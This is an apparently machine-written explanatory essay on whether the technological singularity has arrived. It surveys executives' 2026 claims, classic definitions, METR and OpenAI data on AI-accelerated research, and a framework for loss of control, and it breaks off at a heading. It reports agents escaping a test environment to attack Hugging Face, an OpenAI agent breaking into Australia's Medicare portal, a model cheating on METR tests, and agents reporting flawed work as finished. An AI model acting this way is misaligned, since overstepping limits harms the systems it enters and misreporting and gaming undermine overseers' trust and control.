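# Has the Singularity Already Arrived? Runaway Technology and Loss of Control Without a Decisive Event

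## The claim that the singularity has already arrived

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so self-driven, that people can no longer predict or control it. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. In the best-known version of the idea, machines with artificial intelligence (AI) that can design better machines would start a chain of improvements, each arriving sooner than the last, that people could neither follow nor stop. For decades, the people who discussed the idea were mostly science fiction writers and futurists. In 2026, the heads of several AI companies began to describe the singularity as already under way.

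Their companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. A current AI model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the network on enormous amounts of text and other data, then fixes them before anyone uses the model. An AI agent is a system that runs such a model in a loop, so that it can write code, run it, read the error message and try again until the task is done. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, gives social media feeds as an example of misalignment, since they keep people scrolling at the expense of what those people want in the long run. An AI takeover, as in films, would mean AI systems seizing power from people by force or deception.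 No executive announced a takeover in 2026, and most of them thought their news was good.

### What the executives said

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, was the first to make the claim. He said on a podcast in early January that the world had entered the singularity, by which he meant, LaPresse (2026) reported, a point of no return like the event horizon of a black hole (the boundary past which nothing gets back out), followed by an era of extraordinary abundance. That month he also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity", which Electrek (2026) added to a long list of his AI predictions, most of them already missed. By the end of January he was claiming only "the very early stages", in response, according to Fortune (2026), to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another. In July he wrote that "We are in the Singularity". In November the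 mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, worked out with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Musk replied that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) had arrived, and welcomed everyone to the singularity. These repeated announcements are hard to reconcile with his idea of a point of no return. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that his November reply named no model and offered no evidence.

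Altman, who heads OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that it was easy to see why he might have a point. But Altman had made much the same claim thirteen months before, in the 2025 essay, which put humanity "past the event horizon". He described a gradual change with no visible break, in which people are amazed by a new capability, then get used to it, then expect it, and the singularity "happens bit by bit". His main evidence was that researchers now use AI to do AI research. He called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors with little human help, but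 said it was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code unaided.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more careful. He closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he interpreted the word to mean the era people are living in now, and he pointed to agents that had begun to work and to faster progress in coding, science and mathematics. In June, at a Stanford event that McDowell (2026) wrote up, he said that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills. These descriptions are slightly inconsistent, because "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead, while the interview describes it as already under way.

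Others in the industry avoid the word. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving" and warned, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported, that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

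### What the word has meant

The oldest use of the term comes second-hand, from *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanisław Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing the way people live. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Von Neumann foresaw the end of a way of life, and the recollection does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a particularly bad kind of singularity, near which a function neither settles down nor simply grows without limit. Nobody can now tell whether von Neumann meant the technical term or Ulam supplied it.

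The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), though he did not use the word singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good put the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth of the economist J. M. Keynes to the world, but conceded that the value might be negative.

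Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the word and the mechanism together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would be a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This could happen through AI, but he also thought that large computer networks might "wake up", that people might become superhuman by joining closely with their computers, or that biologists might improve the human brain. He dropped Good's condition, writing that a machine of that kind would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected the notion to become commonplace as the date approached, as it had by 2026.

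Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to popularise the term, had a more optimistic view of the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his expectation that the merger will multiply human intelligence "a billion fold". In his version, accelerating technology doesn't leave human intelligence behind because the two have merged.

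The authorities disagree even about what kind of thing they are describing. Good's explosion begins with a testable event, the point at which some machine beats everyone at every intellectual activity. Vinge also calls his singularity an event, over "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and Kurzweil gives his a date. Hassabis and Altman are talking about a period, and people can disagree about when a period began. The statistician Cosma Shalizi holds that the singularity has already happened, in the industrial revolution. Musk's event horizon is a boundary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose remarks appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, took the comparison seriously and pointed out that someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon while everything still seems the same as before. If the singularity is like that, neither Musk nor a sceptic could tell from what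 they see around them whether they had crossed it.

Another difficulty with Altman's version is that the curve he describes has no singularity. He describes "one smooth curve" of exponential progress, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponentials do look like this, but no date along them is special. A quantity that grows exponentially grows in proportion to its own size, so it doubles at equal intervals forever. To reach infinity at a finite date, it would have to grow faster, for instance in proportion to its square. Amodei's "AI exponential" is the more exact name for what Altman describes.

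### How the critics answered

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. The complaint is fair to all of them except Hassabis, who had offered his interpretation in May. Marcus then went through the available definitions himself. He argued that abundance has not arrived, that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly rehiring, and that people have not merged with computers. On Good's machine, Marcus had once listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current systems could do no more than two. He made that count before the Riemann proof, so it may need revising, but it would have to rise a long way to meet Good's definition. He thought Hassabis's "foothills" was the safer claim.

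Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk's November post by asking what sort of superintelligence still can't drive a car anywhere without help, when most seventeen-year-olds learn in about twenty hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported that he added that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do. These are physical skills, and Good's definition covers only intellectual ones. AI's lack of them counts against Musk if intelligence includes physical skill, which LeCun evidently thinks it does.

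Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), dispute the mechanism. A model's weights are frozen by the time anyone uses it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the experience. Models help to generate training data and write code, but always inside a loop that people started. I think the frozen weights matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest, because Good's argument never needed a machine to alter itself.

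It needs only a machine that can design a better one. Their stronger argument concerns who starts each round, and the industry's own account supports them. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing. Bostrom takes a position between the two camps. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but in highly capable systems that cannot keep learning on the job.

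Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that machines could "surpass" people, because there is no single scale of intelligence on which to compare them. This counts against loose claims that AI is smarter than humans, but not against Good's standard, which compares machines and people one activity at a time and requires the machine to do better at all of them.

Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, described a different test to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He said escaping a test environment would be one part of a singularity, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Good's definition doesn't require an AI to set its own goals, and Jackson's test fits the fear of a takeover better than it fits a singularity.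 People can lose control of a process even when every machine involved is following instructions.

### Three claims in one

Vinge described the singularity as an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The phrase combines three claims that can be true or false separately: that progress feeds on itself, that people cannot predict its results, and that nobody can control it. Good described the first without the third, since his docile machine would set off an explosion that people still controlled. Control can also be lost without a runaway. Vinge read von Neumann as thinking of ordinary technical progress, which can carry a society somewhere that nobody chose. Prediction and control are separate too, since astronomers can predict an eclipse but not prevent it, and a laboratory can cancel an experiment whose result it cannot predict.

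If the future were becoming unpredictable, forecasts made in advance and scored afterwards would show errors that grow as AI advances. Electrek recounts that Musk predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work) by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026, but a forecast that comes in too early is a sign of an eager forecaster and is weak evidence that the future has become unknowable. Altman's essay, which places humanity past the event horizon, also makes dated predictions. He expected systems that produce novel insights in 2026, and by that summer Axios was reporting that frontier models had begun to make original discoveries. He expected robots doing tasks in the real world in 2027, but he finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. By his own account, then, the future became hard to predict about ten years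 ahead of when he wrote. It is also easier to forecast what models will be able to do than what a society will do with them, so a good record on one would prove little about the other.

Whether people can still steer the process depends on what happens when somebody tries to stop or redirect it. Marcus says that "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and adds that greed is the main reason nobody does. Whether he is right depends on who "we" are. OpenAI could switch off its own models in July, but that is not evidence that anyone could halt the industry, in which Hassabis sees "the most ferocious competitive environment" and fears a race to the bottom. If every company is able to stop but none is willing to stop alone, Marcus is right about each company, and the industry as a whole may still be heading somewhere nobody would have chosen. Vinge thought that competition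 made the singularity unavoidable, though he allowed that people could set its starting conditions and so influence its course.

The claim that progress feeds itself is the easiest to measure. Frontier developers have begun to publish figures for the share of AI research that AI systems do, but a high share would not settle the matter, because work may pile up at the steps that still need people, chips or electricity. Stronger evidence would be each generation of models shortening the time to the next, with money and computing power held equal. Vinge also described what the opposite would look like, with hardware performance levelling off because engineers had failed to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Besides research, Altman names two other feedback loops, in which revenue pays for more data centres and robots build more robots. Investors are already driving the first,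 but the second was still a prediction when he wrote.

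## Whether AI progress now feeds on itself

In the loop that Good described, AI systems do part of the work of AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and those do more of the work in the next round. Inside a company, each part of this loop consists of many separate jobs, which *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) lists. Researchers think up a change to the model, write evaluations (tests of whether the change helps), build the software to try it at scale, watch the training for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge the ideas that worked into one very large training run, which produces the next model. Agents can help with any of this, but a failure at one step can hold up all the others, so faster coding doesn't automatically bring a better model sooner.

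OpenAI defines recursive self-improvement as AI speeding up the development of later AI, and by that definition it is well under way. No company has achieved it in the stricter sense, in which people have little left to do. People who disagree about whether the loop has "closed" are often just using different definitions.

### How strong the feedback has to be

The more useful question is how much each round of progress helps the next. Call the capability of AI A, and suppose it grows according to

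dA/dt = c·A^(1+e)

where dA/dt is the increase in A per year. The constant c covers whatever drives research from outside the loop, such as money, chips and human effort. The exponent e is the strength of the feedback. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, c·A^e. If e is zero, that rate never changes and A grows exponentially. If e is negative, the rate falls as A rises, perhaps because easy discoveries run out faster than AI gets better at finding new ones, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If e is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last. The shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, so A becomes infinite on a definite date, and only then does the curve contain a singularity in the mathematical sense.

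With A starting at 1 and c at 0.5 a year, the equation gives these values:

| Feedback | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = -0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4 |
| e = 0 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
| e = 0.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | infinite |

Progress feeds on itself in every row, since the yearly gain keeps growing even when e is -0.5. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research therefore doesn't show which row describes the world. After a year, the highest row is only 14% above the lowest, and few measurements of AI capability are precise enough to detect that difference.

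### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to put a date on such a curve concerned human population, and that date has just passed. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to estimates of world population over about two thousand years. Most animals multiply more slowly as they become crowded, but the three argued that because people cooperate, a larger population finds better ways to support itself, so its growth rate should rise with its numbers. Their formula put the population in year t at 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − t)^0.99, which corresponds to an e of about 1. The divisor reaches zero in mid-November 2026.

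| Year | Fitted curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

For decades the forecast looked too low. In 1975 the world had about 4.1 billion people, compared with 3.6 billion on the curve, and the real population stayed ahead until the mid-1990s. But the growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and was already falling, which a comparison of the totals alone would not have shown for thirty years. The growth rate is now below 1%, whereas the curve required more than 14% in 2020.

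The loop broke at the link between better technology and more people. Food production kept rising, but people had fewer children as they became richer, stayed longer at school and gained access to contraception. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have little more than two now. AI doesn't depend on that link, because a company that earns more can buy chips and run more copies of a model straight away. The 1960 failure is therefore weak evidence that the AI loop will break, but it is a good reason to examine each link and to watch growth rates more closely than levels.

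### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI estimates how long the tasks its researchers give to agents would take a person, and works out how often the agents succeed unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved. This could have raised the figures if they learned what agents are good at, or lowered them if they trusted agents with harder tasks.

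Agents are also doing far more work in total. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reported that agent time per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" a day, where one workday is eight hours of continuous running. Progress in the models has sped up much less. According to the same article, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score devised by the research group Epoch AI. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch itself estimates for the period since late 2024. The comparison may slightly understate the effect of the extra labour, because the two rates cover different periods and much of that labour came too recently to show up in finished models.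 Still, the gap is too wide for the amount of AI labour to serve as a measure of progress.

The share of code that AI writes has the same weakness. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. In autumn 2025, Amodei already put the figure at about 90% for Anthropic. In its September account, OpenAI warns that code is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress.

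Falling prices feed the loop more directly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A fixed budget therefore buys much more AI work each year, but only at a level that an earlier model had already reached. Researchers' bills for the best available models are rising. The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October.

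### What outside testers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tries to measure capability itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which it has a 50% chance of success. This measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

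METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If the horizon is a fair stand-in for A, a positive e would produce a shrinking doubling time. A one-off increase in c, such as a burst of spending on a new training method, would also produce one, but the doubling time would stop shrinking once the spending levelled off.

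The newest models are also too capable for the test to measure well. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring, and only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted the cheating (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

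Real work is harder for agents than these tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used the companies' internal data to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Predictions from the benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so it had expected a gap, but no more than about tenfold. Naam's argument is strong against forecasts that treat a time horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. It is weaker as evidence about the feedback loop, because an agent that fails half the time can still save researchers a lot of work if they can spot its failures quickly.

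The closest outside look at this feedback loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI and gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the true speed-up. This surprised some close followers of the subject. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards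 Potential RSI in 2027*, recalled that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

This is the best evidence yet that the loop is working, but it should be treated with care. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. METR said that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline years, which would inflate the ratio. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. A single step up in the growth rate, however well measured, could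 also come from either a positive e or a larger c, and telling them apart would require seeing the rate keep rising as the models improve.

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems by holding the task fixed. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours to speed up a program that adapts a model, and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is close to the quantity the equation needs, the effect of a better model on the pace of research, but for only one narrow task.

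METR also set agents to work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Starting from an already fast version, with up to $10,000 per run, the best two of six models improved on it by about 1% and 1.5%. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), METR estimated that such gains cost very roughly $2,500 per 1% when people make them. The models tested predate Fable 5, so newer ones may do better. The two experiments suggest that current AI helps a person much more than it can replace one, at least when most of the easy improvements have been made.

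### What still holds the loop back

People's largest remaining role is choosing what to work on. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers between January and August. People at OpenAI set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Researchers whose answers are summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) said that all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September, came from people. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the earliest stage of training developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said an idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. One of them had "no confidence" that the human advantage would last.

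Checking also takes human time. Agents often report work as finished when it contains mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two top scorers on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

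Experiments also need computing power, which agents can't produce through better reasoning. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink, and its staff seem to agree. When asked what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, they gave median answers of 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

The slow steps limit how much automation can speed up research. If agents did half of a company's research instantly, the company would move only twice as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the other half. To move ten times as fast, it would have to hand over 90% of the work. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next twelve months,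 but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion.

Another loop is the one Altman described, in which revenue pays for data centres. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The growth rate appears to rise with size, but Todd also shows that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total therefore sped up partly because the faster-growing company became a larger share of it, which would raise the combined growth rate even if neither company's own rate rose.

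### Tests in the wider economy

If AI progress were already running away across a whole society, it should show up in output and wages as well as in benchmarks. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in final form in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus worked out what signs to look for. They depend mainly on whether computing can replace the other things an economy needs. If it can, people and firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and the growth rate of the whole economy rises toward that of computing. If it can't, computing takes up a shrinking share of spending, and the economy grows only as fast as whatever is still scarce.

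Nordhaus turned this into tests. Before an economic singularity, productivity growth should speed up, the share of income going to owners of capital should climb towards 100%, and information technology should make up more and more of the capital stock. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His result is out of date because his data predate the current models, but the tests can still be used.

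The productivity test is still negative. Official figures put growth in American output per hour worked at a little over 2% in 2025, close to the average since the Second World War. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI's effect had become visible and put the 2025 figure at about 2.7%. Even at that rate, output per hour would take 26 years to double. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that the world economy had grown 3.3% in 2025, and forecast the same for 2026.

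The capital test looks closer to being met. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That money went into building AI, and data-centre construction can boom whether or not the economy later benefits much from it.

This evidence counts against saying that the singularity has arrived, if the word means a change in the whole of human affairs, as it did for von Neumann. It doesn't disprove that AI progress is feeding on itself inside the laboratories, because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

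### Why a runaway could still have a driver

Even if e turns out to be well above zero, people may still be able to steer, because they decide much of what goes into c, including how many chips a company buys and which experiments it runs. In the example with e at 0.5, A becomes infinite after four years. Halving c doubles whatever time remains, so it adds two years if done at the end of the second year, one year at the end of the third, and only six months when six months are left. A fast loop therefore makes steering more urgent and more difficult, but not impossible. A slow process can also have nobody steering it. The growth of world population, for example, slowed mainly because hundreds of millions of families made separate choices.

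AI companies try to decide in advance when to slow down. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

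OpenAI has paused training once. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. In August it found early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and allowed work on that model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction held back one model but hardly changed the total amount of computing in that work.

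## What it takes to be in control

When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, it kept a possibly dangerous model inside more secure environments but barely slowed its research as a whole. Whether the company was in control that week depends on whether its goal was to contain the model or to slow its research. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly ties control to goals, defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, or, more briefly, to "set and get goals".

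Some goals can't be used to show control. Nobody can reliably win a lottery without cheating, so no player controls the result, and the sun comes up whatever anyone does, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what is plausible and how often the goal must be met, which makes the definition easy to apply and perhaps too easy to satisfy.

Official definitions of loss of control usually concern whether people can direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Chin and colleagues focus more on whether people can still get what they want, which doesn't always require control over the machine. A shepherd with a good dog can move the flock without directing each sheep. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. A court that receives more AI-generated evidence than it can check has lost some control over its verdicts, although no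 AI system is running the court.

On this account, being in control requires the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, enough possible responses to deal with whatever comes up, and smaller goals that serve the larger ones. If any of these conditions fails, some control is lost.

### Goals that can change

A parliament without a majority for any proposal can't set a goal on the deadlocked question. More often, people can set goals but fail to change them. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who finds the road to the airport closed, refuses to leave the planned route, misses the flight and loses a holiday that a detour would have saved.

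Goals can also drift. Chin and colleagues give the example of psychology, where the aim of publishing good research has reportedly given way to publishing a lot of it. A failure like this is hard to notice from inside because the researchers still set and reach goals, and by the new standard they are doing well.

### The control loop

Someone with a goal has to find out what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then check what the intervention did. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A political party may rely on a poll it took before a scandal. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make a seal on the space shuttle Challenger fail, but managers launched it anyway. A hospital may choose the right operation and perform it too late.

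Engineers who work on dangerous machinery think about accidents in much the same way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these engineers' established methods to AI. The method treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. The analyst maps the controller, the sensors, the actuators (the parts that carry out decisions) and the delays between them, then looks for ways the system could fail even if every part worked as designed, for example because of a delay.

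Suppose a regulator reviews the capability of AI models once a year, while capability doubles every four months, the latest doubling time for METR's time horizon. Capability then doubles three times between reviews, an eightfold increase. In general, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d), where T is the time between reviews and d is the doubling time. If the regulator needs six months to turn each review into an enforceable rule, capability has grown 2.8-fold since the review when the rule takes effect, and nearly 23-fold when the next year's rule replaces it.

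Growth alone doesn't defeat the regulator, though. A regulator who knows the doubling time can write limits that change on a schedule and anticipate the eightfold change. The problem is a wrong forecast. A regulator who planned on the seven-month doubling in METR's original paper would expect capability to grow 3.3-fold in a year, which is too low by a factor of 2.4. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that a good regulator must have a model of whatever it regulates, and a good enough model makes up for some slowness. A regulator can also lose control of a slow process by checking it too rarely. Chin and colleagues imagine a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which would fail in ordinary weather.

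### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was internal, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

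OpenAI itself was slow to find out. Its security team recorded the break-in by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the gap by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to an address for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked that inbox once a day and saw the message after a day and a half. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

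The inbox made headlines, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that a minister admitted the agency could handle it better. But the prime minister's office heard of the break-in 92 days after it happened, and OpenAI didn't write for the first 83. Checking the inbox every hour would have saved a day and a half. The government's more serious failure was that its own systems detected nothing, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia learned what the agent had done only because OpenAI eventually looked and told it.

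The harm in this case was small. Someone would probably have noticed a destructive break-in sooner, but quiet ones are harder to detect. Something that doubles every four months grows by about two thirds in three months, so by the time a government understands an incident like this, the agents it needs to worry about may be considerably more capable than the one that caused it.

### Enough possible responses

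Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of different states something can be in or different things it can do. Suppose twelve different disturbances can hit a system, and under any single response each would lead to a different outcome. A controller with four responses cannot narrow the outcomes to fewer than three, because 12 divided by 4 is 3. To get the one desired outcome every time, it needs twelve responses.

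A heater that copes with ordinary winters may still be too weak for a blizzard, and an office that can handle one complaint can't handle a thousand on the same morning. Sometimes a system has the means to respond but doesn't use them. Chin and colleagues call everything a system could do its intrinsic variety, and what it will actually do its effective variety. In 2014 the Swiss air force had fighter jets but operated only in office hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours.

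Companies can reduce their own variety by accident. In 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, far faster than its staff did. Klarna let its workforce shrink, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. It had assumed that because the assistant was good at common questions, it could answer all of them.

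### Goals that pull together

Most large goals depend on other people, who have goals of their own. A delivery company might pay its drivers a bonus for every barcode they scan at the right address. A dishonest driver could then scan the codes and keep the parcels, in which case the driver would be fully in control but the company would not.

Goals can also conflict when neither party works for the other. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon each used software to set prices, and the two programs reacted to each other until the price of a book about flies passed $23 million. Nobody could sell it at that price, although both programs were following their owners' instructions.

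The agent in the Medicare case also pursued a smaller goal in a way that did not serve the larger one. OpenAI wanted it to find figures on medical spending as part of a test, but it broke into a government server to get them. The company said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

Stricter instructions would keep a driver's goals closer to the company's, but leave the driver fewer ways to get around a blocked road. Chin and colleagues think that anyone who relies on others has to keep balancing alignment against variety in this way, and that too much of either can defeat the larger goal.

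### Whose control, and at what level

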